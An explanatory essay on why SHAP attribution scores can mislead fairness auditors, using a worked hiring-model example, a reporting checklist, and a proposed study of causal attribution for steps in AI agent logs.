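An auditor sees only the inputs and outputs. She examines the case of a woman with a test mark of 80, a degree, a certificate and a career gap, who got 62 points and no interview. The baseline is a man with a mark of 65 and no degree, certificate or career gap, who would get 50 points. The table shows the woman's SHAP values and what happens when the auditor replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value.

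| Feature | SHAP value | Share of total absolute score | Rating after replacement | Interview? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills test | 6 | 30% | 56 | No |
| Degree | 5 | 25% | 62 | No |
| Certificate | 5 | 25% | 62 | No |
| Career gap | −4 | 20% | 70 | Yes |
| Sex | 0 | 0% | 66 | Yes |

The SHAP values are exact and add up to the 12-point difference between the two applicants. But the two features whose replacement would have got her an interview have the smallest absolute values. An auditor who relied on these values could make six mistakes.

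If the auditor turns the scores into percentages of the decision, the report might say that the skills test accounted for 30 per cent and sex for none, even though a man with the same record would have got an interview. A woman with grounds for a complaint would then be told that her sex played no part. The percentages are shares of the total absolute score, which is an arbitrary choice of denominator. Dividing by the net 12 points instead would raise the test's share to 50 per cent. To find out which features could have changed the decision, the auditor should replace their values, alone and in groups, and check whether the applicant passes.

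A SHAP score of zero for sex doesn't prove that the company's model ignores sex. Here, the zero is the average of a 4-point gain without the career gap and a 4-point loss with it. If the company cites the zero as evidence that its model ignores sex and the auditor accepts the claim, the discrimination continues with her approval. She should instead change the recorded sex of many applicants whose records the company didn't use for training. A single changed rating proves that the model uses sex. If no rating changes, she should also replace fields that could reveal an applicant's sex, such as maternity leave, because the model can use them in place of the recorded sex.

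Data preparation can also make a feature look unimportant. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that ordinary choices, such as how to group ages or encode race, can change a feature's apparent importance. They warn that someone could exploit this to hide discrimination.

Suppose company policy allows sex, a protected feature, to make up at most 10 per cent of the total absolute score. A woman with the same record but no career gap has scores of 6 for the test, 5 each for the degree and certificate, and 4 for sex. Sex has a 20 per cent share, so the model fails. If the company makes the test worth 26 points instead of 6, the share falls to 10 per cent and the model passes, although her sex still adds 4 points. The company can therefore meet the threshold without reducing the influence of sex.

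A better standard would limit how many held-out applicants get a different decision when the auditor changes their recorded sex. The auditor should also compare the invitation rates of men and women, because a model can disadvantage women through other features, as with postcode in the credit model.

The size of a SHAP value depends on the scale of the model's output. If the company switched to ratings from 0 to 10 with a pass mark of 6.5, every SHAP value would shrink to a tenth of its size, but no decision would change. The problem is harder to notice when one model's scores are in log-odds and another's are in probabilities, because the same change in log-odds can be a large or a small change in probability. An employer who chooses the model with the smaller attribution to sex may therefore buy the more discriminatory one. The auditor can compare the models fairly by making the same replacements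 for the same held-out applicants and counting how many decisions change.

Engineers who worked down the table, fixing fields in order of score, would reach sex last. They might first spend weeks on the degree and certificate fields, although replacing either one alone changes nothing for this applicant. As with attribution patching, the scores can help engineers choose what to measure, but they should set priorities based on the measured effects.

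Even then, replacing a feature in the current model doesn't show what will happen after a fix. If the engineers delete the sex field and retrain, the new model may infer sex from other fields. They should retrain the model without the sex field, and again without the fields that could stand in for it, then compare accuracy and invitation rates on held-out applicants.

**Changing an input will not necessarily change the output by that input's score.** The applicant needs 3 more points, but retaking the test would not earn them, even though the test contributed 6. She already has 80 marks, and the model gives no credit for more. Her career gap has a score of −4, but without it her rating would have been 8 points higher. A careers adviser should run the model with the proposed change, along with any other inputs that would change as a result. This would not show whether a higher mark would make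 her better at the job, which would require evidence about the performance of people the company has hired.

### Where the sizes are useful

The skills test is the only feature in the table whose score equals its intervention effect, because it doesn't interact with the others. In an additive model, where no features interact, every feature's score equals its effect, as long as the scores and the replacements use the same baseline. The scores of several features also add up to the effect of replacing them together. It then makes sense to say that one feature contributed twice as many points as another.

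Attribution sizes can also help engineers find bugs in models that aren't additive. If the application number has one of the largest scores, something is probably wrong with the data or the model, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent checking it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a way to test how well an attribution method finds such problems. Researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that gives away the answer, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the method ranks it near the top.

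The same survey cites an experiment in which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez trained models with a penalty on large gradients for inputs that people had marked as irrelevant. The penalty steered the models away from those inputs, and the models stayed accurate. The gradients didn't have to measure influence exactly, because the researchers could judge the method by the models it produced.

Attributions are also useful for comparing versions of a model, if the applicants, features, baseline and output scale stay the same. If the average absolute score for career gaps jumps from 0.5 to 4 after an update, the model has changed in a way worth investigating. An unchanged score is less informative. If an update doubled the adjustments for women to 8 points in each direction, the score for sex in the table would still be zero, although the woman's rating would fall from 62 to 58.

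### A checklist for reporting attributions

Many of these mistakes are easier to spot if the auditor states how she calculated the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for this purpose. The table applies it to the hiring audit.

| Item | What to report | In the hiring audit |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the output | The rating, not the interview decision |
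| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any changes made for display | Five fields, with signed scores and no rescaling |
| R3 | The baseline | A man with 65 marks and no degree, certificate or career gap |
| R4 | What stands in for an absent feature | The baseline value, with the other features unchanged |
| R5 | The path or the sampling method | All 120 orders of the five features |
| R6 | The mathematical properties that hold | Completeness: the scores add up to 12 points |
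| R7 | Approximation, random seeds and uncertainty | Exact calculation, so no sampling error |
| R8 | Sanity checks | Whether the scores change when the auditor randomises the model |
| R9 | Tests of faithfulness and stability | The measured replacements, and scores for similar applicants |
| R10 | Known ways the method can fail here | A degree can replace a certificate, and the effect of sex depends on the career gap |

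The survey presents the checklist as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. In its example, a credit model with 14 features, the R10 entry includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. The R9 entry gives one measure of faithfulness but none of stability, although R9 requires both.

The checklist makes scores easier to reproduce, but an author can complete it and still misread them. A deletion test, which checks only the order of the scores, is enough to meet R9's requirement for a measure of faithfulness, so an author could pass it and then make claims about ratios. It would help to add an item where the author states whether the claim is about an order, a ratio or an amount, and which measured effect supports it.

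### Logs of AI agents

AI agents raise a similar problem because they reach a decision in several steps, such as searching records, calling other software and writing a recommendation. Their logs often record how long each step took and how much text it produced, and readers may wrongly assume that the longest steps were the main causes of the decision.

Mahale (2026) preregistered an experiment to test this in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, but hasn't run it because it requires access to a live system that makes regulated decisions. The experiment would rank the steps of each decision by duration, by the amount of text produced and by whether the step took the final action. It would then compare these rankings with the measured effect of redrawing each step's action while later steps respond using their original random draws.

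No one has run the experiment yet, but Mahale predicts a Kendall correlation clearly below 0.5, meaning the logs would put fewer than about three quarters of pairs in the right order. The main test is whether the log rankings favour recent or wordy steps even after accounting for those steps' measured effects. Mahale also expects that in some decisions the logs will rank the dominant step as negligible.

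A small worked example in the same paper shows that measured effects also need careful interpretation, because an effect of zero in a single run doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. One step retrieves a 0 or a 1. A later step copies that value 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the output is the average of the two values. When the later step reverses the value, the output is 0.5 whatever the first step retrieved, so changing the retrieved value has no effect. But if the later step's value stays fixed, redrawing the retrieved value moves the output by 0.25 on average.

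Using new random draws for the later steps causes the opposite error. Suppose an irrelevant step comes before the retrieval. Redrawing everything after it also redraws the retrieved value, so the irrelevant step appears to have the same effect as the retrieval. To avoid this, Mahale proposes logging the original random draws.

In the European Union, people affected by certain high-risk AI systems have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026, but the duty to build automatic logging into those systems doesn't apply until 2 December 2027. Mahale points out that the right doesn't require an explanation of which step caused the decision. If someone asks for one anyway, the company may not have kept the records needed to work it out.
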